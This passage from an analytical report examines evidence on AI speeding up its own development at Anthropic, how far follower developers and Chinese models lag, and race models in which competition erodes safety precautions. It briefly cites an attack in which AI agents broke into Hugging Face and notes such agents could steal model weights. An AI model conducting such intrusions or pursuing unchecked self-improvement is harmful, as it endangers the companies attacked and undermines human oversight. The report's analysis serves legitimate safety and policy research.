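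There is less evidence that AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues include this among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

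### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR published a more independent estimate on 5 November 2026. Its investigators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they went through internal data and held about 15 interviews. Their combined effort came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

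METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about method. Bot Mutiny reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

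METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because its earlier scores were too low. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out the view that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He writes that one could argue for this view from released models alone. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9.

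Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August the company wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. According to Mowshowitz, the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

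All these figures are within METR's range, so the measurements don't conflict. They matter more for Anthropic's safety rules, which set thresholds for this kind of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

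Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

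### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

New training methods can cause a similar acceleration, so a doubling of the pace of AI progress is not enough to show that AI research is accelerating itself. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, ability rose about two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to give models more computing power to answer each question.

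In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By the time of METR's investigation, users of the company's most capable internal model gave an average estimate of about 12 times, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Such answers are hard to interpret. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The 12-fold figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. METR's survey of technical workers elsewhere, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

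A 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes about half as long. People who spend their days on the faster part may honestly report 12-fold gains while training runs, experiments and decisions limit the company's overall speedup.

Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. He cites a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

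### The 15% threshold

A doubled pace might simply stay doubled. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must add enough to research to overcome the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much is enough by multiplying three numbers:

- the returns to research effort, r;
- the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
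- the number of points that AI gains from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on improving algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute. The second is almost unknown, so they calculate that it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

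If r is 1, research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to maintain the pace of progress, because further progress becomes harder. On the figures above, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to an AI's score. To maintain the pace, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously. If they more than double it, progress speeds up.

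Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one had found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the later staff survey suggests, the gain was ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

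Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their labour is only part of what research needs. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research as a whole, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, which works out to roughly 3% per point. The comparison also mixes two models, since the staff were rating Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

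The figure is also an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The newer staff estimates fit this pattern. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model, the gain per point reached the threshold as long as the two models are at most about 4.5 points apart. If labour counts for only a third of research, the models would have to be within 1.5 points of each other.

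In a separate note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How uncertain r is

The 15% threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, because faster improvement from the same research effort implies a higher r. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, while others cover the whole training process. The table applies their formula to each estimate, assuming that research effort triples each year.

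| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold is below the 9% that the staff survey implies, so the acceleration could already be sustaining itself. With 3% per point, it would fall short of the threshold in every row.

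Research effort is also difficult to measure. Estimates of staff growth usually count all of a company's employees, including many who do no research. No public data show how much developers spend running AI for research. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of coding agents suggests total research effort may now be rising faster than threefold a year. If so, and if algorithms are improving only threefold a year, r would be below 1.

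The method also assumes steady growth. That assumption was reasonable up to 2024, but it would no longer hold if AI had begun to speed up research, which is when people most want to know r.

### Computing power, scale and data

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted that analysis, so other researchers can't judge how strong it is.

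Outside the companies, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their 2025 study, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, uses changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. A company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper, while a company that needs both together should keep buying them in similar proportions. The results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

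Events at OpenAI suggest that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week the computing power assigned to training models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If AI systems that do research mainly propose more experiments, they will speed up progress less than one would expect from their number, unless they also choose better experiments.

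Another difficulty is that some algorithms work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms had made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to about 98 times for the largest models and less than eight times for small ones. Much of the past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, which an acceleration driven only by software would lack.

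This also makes the calibration's figure of 6.5 less reliable, because it is based on the assumption that doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps as much as doubling training compute. If an algorithm helps only very large models, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain fewer points from it, and the threshold would be higher.

Some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Better filtering of training text seems to give a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic about the tasks and examples that developers use later in training, because AI systems could help create them. Data would then be part of the feedback loop instead of a limit on it.

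### A narrow acceleration

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's strongest results are on problems whose score a computer can check. Both could therefore hold even if AI is speeding up only a few kinds of work.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Surveys of business managers show little broad effect so far. In one survey they cite, of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

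This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because slow adoption could explain it as well as narrow ability could. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, is more direct evidence. It showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, though the other three did. A company that tracks only a few tests could mistake progress on those tests for general progress.

A narrow acceleration might spread to other areas. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either could make AI better at tasks for which data is scarce. But if finding such methods requires research taste that narrow training doesn't provide, the acceleration could end before it spreads.

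### What researchers expect

Forecasters have mostly expected less acceleration than METR now reports. In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

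The forecasts and METR's result are roughly comparable, because the capabilities index has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the doubling is real and holds across the industry, the pace of progress is already part of the way to the tripling that most forecasters thought unlikely. The forecasters are more likely to be right if the increase is closer to 1.4 times, the figure for all developers' models.

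People inside the companies tend to expect more acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for work that Claude leads and found that Claude could lead most research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. The gap between Claude's scores on running experiments and on choosing them is a reason to doubt that assumption.

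### Measurements that would settle the question

Developers could narrow much of this uncertainty without revealing how their algorithms work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI. These figures would allow a much better estimate of r. They also ask developers to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be more informative than the share of code it writes.

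McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. Outsiders need that analysis to include the inputs to the calculation, and scores for unreleased models that they can compare with scores for other companies' models, because another headline figure alone would add little.

A developer could test whether computing power limits research by randomly varying how much labour and computing each team gets for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, a fixed stock of chips would greatly limit what millions of AI researchers could achieve.

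The most important unknown is how much a better AI adds to research productivity. A company could measure this by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing budget. If the models were five points apart and each point raised productivity by 15%, the teams with the newer model would be about twice as productive. At 3% per point, they would be only about 16% more productive. The company would need to measure improvements that still work in full-size models, because teams could write more code and speed up small test programs without producing any such improvements. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point is still rising.

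## Evidence on whether leads grow or shrink

The same lag in months is a larger lead when progress is faster. As a purely arithmetic example, suppose software quality doubles every 4.5 months and a follower is three months behind. The leader's software is then 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6, times as good as the follower's. Now suppose research speeds up as in the earlier 17-month example, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the one before. At the end of the ninth doubling, the previous three months contain almost four doublings. If the follower is still three months behind, the leader's software is about 14 times as good. If the lag has shrunk to half a month, it is only about 2 times as good.

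To keep the ratio at 1.6, the lag would have to fall to about ten days. If the lag shrinks by a smaller proportion than the doubling time, the leader's advantage grows even though the follower is fewer months behind. For example, if the lag fell from four months to three while the doubling time fell from 4.5 months to 2.25, the leader's advantage would rise from 1.9 times to 2.5 times.

### How often the lead changes hands

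Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

This count understates how long companies stay ahead, because it tracks individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. In 2025, three OpenAI models in a row (o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) led from June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November.

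Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Some of the underlying results come from developers' own reports, which Epoch AI says may be cherry-picked. To reduce the bias, it runs its own tests and collects independent results.

The leading American companies were close together in the spring of 2026. In Epoch AI's data to late May, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. On the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so OpenAI's 4-point lead over Meta was equivalent to slightly less than one doubling. None of these companies had a lead in released models that looks close to a decisive strategic advantage.

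### How far behind the followers are

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, but many other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and change those models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are *open-weight* in this sense, so estimates of how far open models lag and of how far China lags mostly describe the same companies.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was four months behind the leading model, on average, from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. Four months is a generous estimate of how close the open models were. The lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same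 as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

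The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Followers | Period or model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
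| AISI, hacking only | Open-weight models | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, hacking only | Open-weight models | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | Chinese models | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |

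These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of open models' lag grew slightly, while AISI's shrank. AISI's result is the best evidence that followers are catching up, but it doesn't show that the leaders' advantage in ability is shrinking. Although the midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half, the leaders' advantage in hacking ability still grew if the frontier was improving more than about 1.45 times as fast as before. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match them.

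### Claims that China has caught up

Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the US lead over China is shrinking. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, says China is closing the gap rapidly and that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that China's lag might reach nine months.

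Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them made one that worked perfectly. A task that most models can complete is useful for comparing their prices, but not for identifying the most capable one.

A gap in percentage points has the same weakness. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. The gap was therefore 2 points on the first test and 38 on the second. As models approach full marks on old tests, the gap between them shrinks whether or not the follower is catching up.

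Private tests also guard against models that have learned the answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that Z.ai couldn't have trained on. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

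There is less evidence on Kimi K3. CAISI's preliminary estimate of its hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks. The better measurements are consistent with a lag of about six months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure of six and a half months.

### Systems that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare released models, apart from a few that companies let governments test early. The systems that developers use for their own research matter most for a takeoff, and they may be considerably better. Epoch AI warns that leading companies hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its examples include a mathematics system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 without releasing it. The newest models in METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace were not public either.

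Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its model as soon as it is ready. If the follower's model matches one the leader released four months earlier, the real lag is seven months. If the leader later keeps its models private for six months, as it may well do once they are very useful for research, the real lag grows to ten months, although the lag between releases is still four.

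The error is smaller when the companies being compared delay their releases for about equally long. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wait three months, ranking them by their public releases gives about the right order. But outsiders don't know how long each company waits.

### What helps followers catch up

Publishing weights helps the developers furthest behind most. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can start where Z.ai finished, which increases the number of competent followers but doesn't bring Z.ai closer to OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American developers at the frontier with a changing group of dozens in China. In April 2026 the best models from Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot were within two points of one another on Epoch's index, so an American leader that stopped one of them would hardly have lengthened its lead over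 China.

Followers can also learn from a leader's model without seeing its weights, by collecting its answers to many questions and training their own model to give similar ones. Researchers call this *distillation*. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They hadn't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

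If Graphistry is right, the copying was fast but incomplete. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5. CAISI scored it at 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. A follower that learns only from a leader's answers may get close quickly but still need its own research to catch up.

Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. They can't take the weights, but they know which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. This strengthens Chinese developers, but fewer people may now return to China with what they learned at an American company.

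Stealing a model's weights could close a gap faster than any of this, because the thief gets a model that is already trained. It is hard to know how often this happens, since a successful thief has reason to keep quiet. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a company that hosts AI models, and a state or a rival developer could use similar agents to steal weights.

### Chips, money and secrecy

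80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. To match a rival with 16 times the chips, a developer would need algorithms 16 times as efficient, which would take 18 months if efficiency doubled every 4.5 months. Chinese models are much less than 18 months behind American ones. The comparison is rough, because several American companies share those chips and use many of them to serve customers, but it suggests that Chinese developers get much of their progress from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks they could not keep up without American help, including American chips.

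This kind of help is also easy to withdraw. A government can restrict chip sales, and a developer can block customers who seem to be copying its model. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. The leader could also stop selling access to its best model. It would lose revenue, but followers would have nothing new to copy.

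Chips will matter more as AI systems take over research. A developer with few chips can now partly make up for the shortage with talented researchers, but once AI does the research, the number of chips will also limit the number of researchers. In the growth equation for automated research, the pace of software progress depends on research labour raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.7, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's AI labour and equally good software improves that software about a seventh as fast, unless it can copy the leader's advances. So a lag that has stayed near six months while people did most of the research might grow quickly once AI does most of it.

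The financial evidence is less one-sided. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and it is hard to earn much from a model that anyone can download. But investors have been willing to pay for future revenue. Z.ai had sales of $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. The American companies remain far larger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies are investing more, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

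Followers attract customers with low prices. In Businessweek's test, the coffee website cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. One company, Polsia, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to Chinese models. But customers such as Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models on local servers, which may bring the developers little or no income to spend on chips.

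A lower price can also make up for some lack of ability. At advertised prices, an attempt at one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with the stronger model cost as much as about 71 with the weaker one. The extra attempts help when a task needs luck or many tries, but not if the weaker model always gets stuck at the same step.

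Secrecy widens leads, but its effect is hard to measure. If the details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would help a rival, then Anthropic has methods that haven't spread yet, and nobody knows how long that will last.

On balance, the ordinary spread of technology has kept followers' lag to about half a year, but it hasn't clearly shortened that lag as progress has sped up. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast as before, a six-month lag behind Anthropic now means twice as many points on Epoch's index as it used to.

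### Whether rivals would allow a lead

Followers who can't catch up might try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain an AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would sabotage the project first, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres.

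Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, so the threat of sabotage is believable. Each state would then expect a rush for dominance to end in sabotage, and would have no reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some form of inspection.

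Chan and colleagues also think the prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. They list this among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of such action keeps the peace.

The main criticism is that rivals may not see the lead in time. Unlike a nuclear attack, a software breakthrough may go unnoticed by outsiders. In the example at the start of this section, a rival relying on three-month-old intelligence would underestimate the leader's software by a factor of 1.6 at the beginning and 14 after 17 months. The threat therefore weakens as the leader gets closer to winning. A state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, but acting on weak evidence may start a war over a routine training run.

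It is also not obvious which lead should trigger an attack. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, describes a related uncertainty on the American side. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and most of the policies she looked at seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. If the leader can't say how large a lead is enough, its rivals will struggle to tell it which lead they won't accept.

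Sabotage might also only delay the leader. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers still know what they discovered. If the attack delays a leader by two months and its rival is six months behind, the leader is still ahead. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, or damage chip supplies enough to slow everyone.

Even a perfect deterrent between states would not stop one company from pulling ahead of others in the same country. The United States might be deterred from seeking dominance over China while one American company gained enough of a lead to dominate its American competitors. The US government could intervene, but whether it did would depend mostly on domestic law and politics.

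### Comparing systems before release

The most useful missing figure is the gap between the systems developers use internally and the ones they sell. A developer could report when each new system first helped with research, how it scored then on a common set of private tests, and when it was released. Outsiders could then measure the lags between developers from first internal use, and see whether companies were keeping their best systems private for longer.

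Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report regularly on AI research to officials and independent auditors. They found that current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company must report. Government testers already have some of the means to check such reports. CAISI has private tests, and it ran its comparison on a version of Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off. Developers in other countries are harder to check, because no American or British agency can demand to see their internal systems.

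Anyone collecting these figures should divide each lag by the current doubling time, which gives the leader's advantage in doublings. A lag of six months with a doubling time of 4.5 months puts the leader about 2.5 times ahead. If the doubling time halves and the lag stays the same, the leader is more than six times ahead. If both halve, the leader is still about 2.5 times ahead.

The restrictions on China test how much copying matters. If Chinese models slip to nine months behind after American companies block distillation and the government tightens chip exports, then access to American models and chips did much to keep them close. If the lag stays near six months despite both measures, that would suggest that Chinese developers can keep up through their own research, or that they are getting around the restrictions. Comparing developers that lost only their access to American models with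 those that also lost their access to chips would help separate the two causes.

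## Evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful

A developer months ahead of its rivals can stop to test a worrying system and still finish first, but one only days ahead may lose its place by stopping. Competition could therefore make AI more dangerous even if every developer would prefer to be careful. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with mathematical models, but in 2026 several companies had to make this choice in public.

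### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

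A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.7. Under the equations, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This gives it a score of 0.2. To beat that, the follower would need a safety level below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The follower therefore has no reason to lower its safety level enough to win, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

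With an enmity of 1, the leader could adopt a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk would be 70%. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of at least 0.5, it could be completely safe.

The calculation changes if no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose μ and the enmity are both 1, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But its AI is 0.01 less likely to work in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team changes its level, and the risk is 50%.

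The table applies the equations to several cases, averaging over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

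Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ, because differences in skill then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capabilities. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

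In the model, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Knowing about rivals can be more or less dangerous than teams knowing only about themselves, depending on the enmity between teams and on μ, as the last two rows show.

### Luck and the loser's mistakes

In this race the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A race is *decisive* if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. On the paper's scale, a score 0.1 higher than a rival's gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If luck matters a great deal, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so the state has less reason to do it.

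Luck also changes what happens when rivals learn about each other. Those who find they are far apart feel less pressure, while those who find they are close drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes the race safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness of about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the race to build long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States, which couldn't check, believed it was far behind and rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows how secrecy can drive a race, but it concerns the number of weapons and gives little evidence on whether engineers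 became careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

The other change is to let the loser cause a disaster too. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions, while its safety depends partly on its rival. If enmity is at its maximum, neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, and half of overall safety depends on the loser, each side takes only half as many precautions as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This model fits AI better than one in which only the winner is dangerous, because an AI system can do harm before its developer wins, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

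### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

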